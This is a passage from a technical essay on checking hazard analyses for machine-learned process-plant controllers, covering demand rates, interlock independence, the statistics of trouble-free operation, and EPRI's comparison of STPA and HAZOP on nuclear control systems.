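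But this calculation covers only a single demand. If the controller gave a dangerous command every week, an interlock that failed once in 100 demands would let through about one accident every two years. The engineer therefore has to limit how often the controller gives dangerous commands. To keep accidents at 0.001 a year with that interlock, all causes together can produce at most 0.1 demands a year. If pumps, valves and people already account for 0.06, the controller can add 0.04, or one dangerous command every 25 years. For a controller that acts once a minute, that is one dangerous command in about 13 million decisions.

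Braband and Schäbe run into the same difficulty. They treat the control system as a black box when deciding how dependable it must be, but then examine what is inside it. They argue that a learned model makes statistical errors, so it must be allotted part of the permitted rate of dangerous failures, and assessors must check whether it stays within that share by examining the model and its training data. For a plant controller, that estimate would depend on how often the plant leaves the training range and what the controller does there, so the analysis would again need the rows that the black-box treatment was supposed to remove.

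Slow harm is another exception, because an interlock reacts only to a reading that is dangerous now. Suppose a pipe has 5 millimetres of metal to spare and loses 0.1 millimetres a year. An optimizer saves heat by running the pipe a little cooler, acid condenses inside, and the loss rises to 1 millimetre a year. The pipe now lasts five years instead of 50, although every temperature stayed within its limits. A careful team could include this in a black-box analysis by asking what would happen if each output continued for a year. In its record for a learned predictor of pipe thickness, Yokogawa warns that corrosion can speed up between inspections. Since the Liaison Council has owners assess each component separately, an owner could have good records for both the predictor and the optimizer without anyone noticing that the optimizer was making pipe thickness harder to predict.

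The interlock must also be independent of the controller in practice. With the heavy feed, a pressure-based gauge on the illustrative column reads a quarter too high. If the low-level interlock uses the same gauge, it acts when the reading falls to 1.8 metres, by which time the true level is 1.44 metres and the tubes have been drying out for some time. Defenders of the black box can fairly reply that this plant never met their condition of an independent interlock, but checking that condition takes more than looking for a second gauge on the drawing.

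People are the least independent safeguard. Braband and Schäbe suggest that a system which only assists a person normally needs no SIL if the person can always override it. That holds only if the person recognises bad advice in time and still knows what to do instead, and both depend partly on how long the person has worked with the system. Suppose a plant has one upset a year and operators correct nine in ten before the interlock has to act, so the demand rate on the interlock is 0.1 a year. If the operators get out of practice and correct only seven in ten, the demand rate rises to 0.3 and accidents triple to 0.003 a year, even though the optimizer has not changed any target. The plant could detect this by timing its crews on a training simulator before installing the controller and every year afterwards.

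## Have the findings been tested in simulation or operation?

Developers have used simulation to test some of the hazards described so far, but they have not published a check of their hazard findings against later operation for any of the six cases compared above. For such a check, developers would need to establish whether the listed hazards were real, whether the safeguards worked, and whether any unlisted hazards appeared. Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. If a reactor never overheats, the listed overheating scenario may not be a real hazard, the safeguards may have stopped it every time, or the conditions for it may never have arisen.

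Engineers have five main kinds of test:

| Test | Were the listed hazards real? | Did the safeguards work? | Did unlisted hazards appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault injection on a simulator | Yes, if the simulator includes the relevant physics | Tests the logic but not the physical valve | Only those the simulator can produce |
| Replay of plant data | Shows a bad command but not its result | Tests alarms and output limits only | Occasionally, as an odd command |
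| Advisory running | Shows a bad proposal but not its result | Tests the operator's check, if somebody logs rejections | Occasionally, as a rejected proposal |
| Closed-loop running with logged interventions | Only if the conditions occur | Yes, each time the plant needs them | Yes, but slowly |
| Incident review | Yes, for what happened | Yes, for what happened | Yes, if investigators have the original list |

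### One hazard in five tests

The heavy feed in the illustrative distillation column, which makes the level gauge read too high, is a useful test case.

In fault injection, engineers introduce a fault on purpose and watch the result. Here they would raise the liquid's density step by step in the simulator. The gauge is set for 600 kilograms per cubic metre and the controller holds the gauge reading at 2.0 metres, so at density *ρ* the true level is 2.0 × 600/*ρ* metres. The level falls to 1.7 metres, where the tubes begin to dry out, at about 706 kilograms per cubic metre. The test would confirm the hazard and show the density at which it begins. Process engineers could then check whether the liquid at the base ever gets that dense.

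This works only if the simulator calculates the gauge reading from the pressure. If it passes the true level to the controller instead, the column looks safe at every density. Developers who both train and test on that simulator will get good scores both times, but the test won't reveal the missing gauge error. NAMAC's main test had this limitation because it used one program for both. A second simulator from a different team helps, although both teams may start from the same design documents. Fault injection also covers only the faults that somebody thinks to inject, and RL-STPA covers only the disturbances that somebody thinks to include.

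Replay is a weaker test of this hazard. On a day with heavy feed, the plant's records show a level close to 2.0 metres, so the controller's commands look reasonable. Engineers would notice the problem only if they compared those commands with a laboratory measurement of density from the same day. There is also only about a one in ten chance that a year of records includes a condition that arises once a decade.

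When the controller runs in advisory mode, an operator might reject its proposal to open the draw-off valve because the temperature at the base of the column is wrong. The rejection is evidence that the controller gives the bad command and that this operator caught it, but not that a less attentive operator would. Engineers could later run each rejected proposal in the simulator to estimate how the column would have responded.

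The real column responds to everything the controller does only in closed-loop running. The log should record every cut-off command, manual takeover, alarm and trip, because a year without accidents could be the result of frequent intervention by the safeguards. Even a complete log can't show whether harm would have followed if an operator hadn't taken over early, and slow damage may not appear in it at all.

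Problems that nobody listed tend to appear in service. NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013) records a meeting on digital control at which the chair, Charles Brown, recalled earlier work on ships' control equipment. Engineers had tested the software for months on hardware nearly identical to the ship's. The systems worked satisfactorily, but small inconsistencies still came up over the following months or years.

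In an incident review, investigators work backward from an event. They can establish that a hazard was real and which safeguards failed, but they need the original analysis to tell whether anyone had listed the hazard. They also need to know how many plants were running to judge how common such incidents are. An incident report may list a "level control failure" without noting that the controller used machine learning.

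The cases discussed here come from developers' papers and announcements, not from a search of incident databases or operators' event reports. The lack of accidents among them is therefore not evidence that learned plant controllers have never caused an accident.

### How much trouble-free running can show

Suppose that dangerous failures happen at a constant rate *λ*. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean run that long would have only a 5 per cent chance:

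e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λ* ≈ 3/*T*

| Time without a dangerous failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 840 hours (the Yokkaichi trial) | About 31 a year |
| 4 years | 0.75 a year |
| 10 years | 0.3 a year |
| 34 years | 0.088 a year, or 0.00001 an hour |

On its own, the 35-day trial rules out only dangerous failure rates above about one every 12 days. Four years rules out rates above one every 16 months. The true rate may be far below these limits.

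The last row matters because IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, limits how rarely owners may assume an ordinary control system places demands on the plant's protection. In IEC (2003), the limit is 0.00001 times an hour, or about once in 11 years. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* treats the limit as still in force, and its description calls the clause probably the most argued-over sentence in the standard. To claim a lower rate, an owner has to build the control system to the safety standard, because SIL 1 begins at 0.00001 an hour for a function that acts continuously.

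An owner would therefore need 3/0.00001 = 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of operation without a dangerous failure to support the lowest failure rate that the standard allows for an ordinary control system. A single dangerous failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 54 years. Braband and Schäbe's figure of 3 million hours is ten times longer because it corresponds to the strict end of SIL 1.

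The limit, 0.088 demands a year, is the lowest rate an owner may assume, and it isn't automatically justified for a new kind of controller. Engineers have decades of experience with conventional loops and can read their rules. Suppose an interlock fails once in 100 demands. At 0.088 demands a year, accidents happen about 0.0009 times a year. If the owner instead uses 0.75 demands a year, the upper bound from four years without a demand, the accident rate is 0.0075 a year, more than eight times as high. A cautious owner could choose the interlock using the higher demand rate and lower that rate as evidence accumulates.

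When owners count an ordinary control system as a safeguard, IEC also limits the risk reduction they can claim for it to less than a factor of ten. Even if a learned controller's supporters believe it prevents 19 in 20 upsets, the owner must assume it prevents fewer than nine in ten.

Counting decisions instead of hours doesn't improve the evidence. A controller that acts every 15 minutes makes about 140,000 decisions in four years. If none of them is dangerous, the upper bound is one dangerous decision in 47,000. At about 35,000 decisions a year, that is again 0.75 dangerous decisions a year.

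The assumption of a constant failure rate is also doubtful, because a trained network's failures are not random. Suppose a network always fails with one type of feed, which arrives on average once in ten years. The plant then has a 67 per cent chance of running for four years without receiving that feed, and its clean record would reflect which feeds the company bought more than how well the controller works. The Yokkaichi trial ran in January and February, so it did not test the controller in summer weather.

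Operation can show that a hazard analysis was wrong much faster than it can show that it was right. IEC 61511 requires owners to write down the demand rate they assume for each safety function. If the assumed rate is 0.1 a year, the chance of two or more demands in four years is about 6 per cent, and the chance of three or more is less than 1 per cent. An owner whose interlock acts that often should suspect the assumed rate.

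### Why a new version restarts the count

If a company installs a retrained controller every January and sees no dangerous failure in four years, the 95% upper bound on the current version's dangerous failure rate is 3 a year, not 0.75, because the plant ran different controllers in the first three years. An engineer who changes one constant in a conventional loop can calculate the effect and keep much of the earlier evidence, but retraining may change the response to conditions that the old version handled well.

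Yokogawa modified its controller after the 840-hour trial at Yokkaichi, so strictly those hours belong to a version that the plant no longer uses.

Restarting the count of operating hours from zero is somewhat harsh if the two versions behave almost identically. Engineers can run both on the same recorded data and simulated faults, and list every situation in which their commands differ. If the differences are confined to start-up, for example, the old record is still useful evidence about steady running. But the comparison covers only recorded or simulated conditions, which are least likely to include rare ones. Changes to the plant, such as a different feed or a faster valve, can also make the old hours less relevant, even if the controller is unchanged.

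### A blind test of STPA

Operation tests the findings slowly, so evidence about the methods themselves is valuable. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body for the power industry, compared several methods on real nuclear control systems and checked whether the methods would have found events that had already happened. Its staff described the work at the 2013 meeting.

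One of the systems was a high-pressure coolant injection pump, which sends water into a reactor in an emergency. A steam turbine drives the pump. Steam reaches the turbine through an admission valve, which opens on demand, and a governor valve, which controls the turbine's speed. The software waits for an enable signal, which arrives when the admission valve is 17 per cent open. If the turbine passes 1,000 revolutions a minute before then, the software closes the governor valve, because a turbine that speeds up without a demand probably has a leaking valve.

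Before a routine test, the admission valve was shut but leaking, and the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions a minute. The governor valve was wide open because the software resets it only at a lower speed. When operators started the system, the turbine had to gain only 300 revolutions a minute, instead of the usual 1,000, to reach the limit. It reached that speed before the enable signal came, and the software shut the pump down. The operators tried two or three times with the same result. Their display showed the water flow but not the turbine's speed, so they couldn't see why.

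Bruce Geddes of EPRI said that everything had worked as designed. Dennis Bley, a committee member, objected that the admission valve had not. John Thomas, then an STPA researcher at MIT, replied that the designers knew valves leak, and that the surprise was how the logic responded to a leak.

Geddes had given Thomas and Blandine Antoine, another MIT researcher, a block diagram of the system without telling them about the event. About three days later they returned a list of ways the system could misbehave. Geddes told them to stop because the cause of the event was on the list. He thought neither a fault tree nor an FMEA of the design would have found that cause.

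This is good evidence that STPA can find a cause of this kind quickly, but it is less clear how closely the list matched the event. Thomas (2018) presented an extract from the list to the NRC in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*. The nearest entry is an enable signal that comes too late, for example because a switch is misaligned or the admission valve opens slowly. The extract doesn't mention a leaking valve or a turbine that is already turning. It also lists the late signal as a cause of opening the governor valve further when the turbine is too fast, whereas in the event the software closed that valve when the plant needed the pump. The full list may have come closer, but the EPRI engineers who judged it a match already knew the cause of the event. Independent judges would have made the test stronger.

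The exercise was also a single test, and one success in one attempt is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a method that finds only one such cause in 20. To show that a method finds at least nine in ten, analysts would need 29 successes in 29 blind tests. Geddes stopped the exercise when the cause appeared, so it did not show how many other entries on the list were real hazards.

### HAZOP's success on another system

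In a chapter of the *STPA Primer*, Nancy Leveson writes that experts applied each method in EPRI's comparison and that only STPA found a real accident. EPRI reports that HAZOP also found a real event, but on a different system.

That system controlled the pumps that circulate cooling water through a power plant's condenser. One of two communication modules in a cabinet had failed. While removing it, technicians dropped a screw, which shorted the circuit board connecting the modules and disabled the other one. Half of the control system lost contact with the rest. The valves on the affected pumps closed, as they were designed to do without a signal, and the plant shut down.

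EPRI's engineers, some with 30 years' experience of FMEA, had left that circuit board out of their FMEA of the system. They found it by applying a HAZOP guide word to the modules' signal. A fault tree had already shown that losing certain pairs of components could stop the plant. But the HAZOP team knew about the event and was looking for a method that would find it, so this was a much easier test than the one Thomas and Antoine took. The team also needed a trained facilitator from Rolls-Royce to guide them through the method at least twice, which doesn't fit well with Leveson's description of experts in each technique.

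The comparison therefore can't show which of the two methods is better. EPRI's staff also told the committee that they developed the examples only far enough to demonstrate each method. The STPA of the coolant-injection system in their report covers a single control action. The staff estimated that completing every method on every example would have taken 500 or 600 pages. Committee member John Stetkar noticed that the table for the circulating-water system left out valves opening when they shouldn't, and he worried that readers would copy the examples like recipes.

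Leveson's chapter also compares another hazard list with a real event. A team spent a year on an FMEA of a blood gas analyser, a medical device, and listed 75 scenarios, but not the one that led to the device's recall. One person then used STPA for two weeks and found 175 scenarios, nine of which led to the behaviour behind the recall. The STPA result is harder to judge than the FMEA result, because Leveson doesn't say whether the analyst knew about the recall. The larger number of scenarios isn't an advantage in itself, since a list can grow through duplicates and trivial entries.

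*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes seminars and workshops on STPA attended by 59 of the regulator's staff. Participants found real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Thomas helped develop STPA, and the exercises were meant to teach the method, not to measure how often it succeeds.

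The staff's reservations are probably the more useful result. The staff noted that the quality of an analysis depends on the people who carry it out, and that the NRC lacked criteria specific enough to judge those people or their results. What STPA finds therefore partly reflects the skill of the analysts. Thomas and Antoine were specialists in the method, and an ordinary plant team might not have found the late signal in three days.

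### What HAZOP teams miss

HAZOP has a much longer history in chemical plants, and its weaknesses are well known. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, call the identification of scenarios an Achilles heel of risk assessment, because many accidents followed scenarios that nobody had considered in the analysis. Teams can miss scenarios because they tire, which is why the usual advice is to meet for only half a day at a time, and because experienced people are often needed elsewhere. Trevor Kletz, an ICI engineer who was there when the method began, also warned that serious hazards may depend on conditions that do not appear on the piping diagram but that somebody on the team knows about. The heavy feed could easily be one of these conditions.

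Pasman and Rogers recommend learning from near misses and upsets after the HAZOP is finished, to find scenarios the team overlooked and new ones that arise as the plant changes. But they report that operators usually know little about the HAZOP of their own plant and sometimes have no access to it, and operators who have never seen it can't recognise that an upset is missing from it. Pasman and Rogers also describe an algorithm that searches accident databases for cases resembling the plant under study, which could supply scenarios the team missed.

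A list can also contain hazards that are not real. Only about 10 to 30 per cent of the scenarios produced by one program that automates HAZOP were correct and useful, although developers of other programs claim much better results. Pasman and Rogers could compare the programs only superficially because nobody had run them all on the same plant.

Before a plant runs, a company can roughly estimate how many hazards its own teams have missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams analyse the same controller separately. One lists 40 hazards, the other lists 30, and 20 hazards are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, its list of 30 implies a total of 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about ten are missing. The real number is probably higher, because teams with the same drawings and guide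 words tend to miss the same hazards.

### How far this applies to learned controllers

All of these comparisons involved conventional systems. The strongest reason to think the blind test's result would apply to learned controllers is that Thomas and Antoine worked from a block diagram, not the software. An analyst of a learned controller is in much the same position, since reading the weights would not help. Thomas and Antoine also found the problem by asking when a command would be unsafe, and that question doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its commands.

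The enable signal was on the analysts' diagram because an engineer had designed it. A network trained to run the same pump might learn to close the governor valve whenever the turbine speeds up early, with nothing on the diagram to suggest it. The analysts could still ask what happens if the valve closes during an emergency, but they would have less to help them work out why it might close.

Confirming the problem would also take more work with a network. Once somebody suspected the late signal, an engineer could look up the two thresholds, 17 per cent and 1,000 revolutions a minute, and see how they conflicted. With a network, engineers would have to run the controller from many starting speeds. Testing every 50 revolutions a minute from 0 to 1,000, with ten different opening times for the admission valve, would take 210 runs, which is easy on a simulator. The difficulty is thinking to start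 the turbine while it is already turning, because developers who reset its speed to zero before each training run would probably do the same before each test.

The weaknesses of HAZOP carry over more directly to learned controllers. Tired teams and incomplete drawings are just as much of a problem, and the team is likely to have less experience of how such a controller fails. Fifty years of conventional accident records help a team imagine what a stuck valve does, but give it little idea of how a neural network responds to a feed that was not in its training data.

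Researchers could run a blind test for learned controllers fairly cheaply. One group would train a controller on a simulated plant and find conditions in which it fails. Other teams would receive only the diagrams and a description of the training, and analyse the system using HAZOP, STPA or both. Judges from neither group would decide which failures each team had found and count the false entries. A test with 30 failures across several plants would provide much more evidence about the methods than EPRI's single event.

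Companies with running controllers could do a simpler test by checking their hazard analyses against operating records. ENEOS Materials, for example, probably has a HAZOP of its column from before January 2022 and records of every trip and manual takeover since. Someone who did not work on the HAZOP could mark which of those events the team had foreseen.
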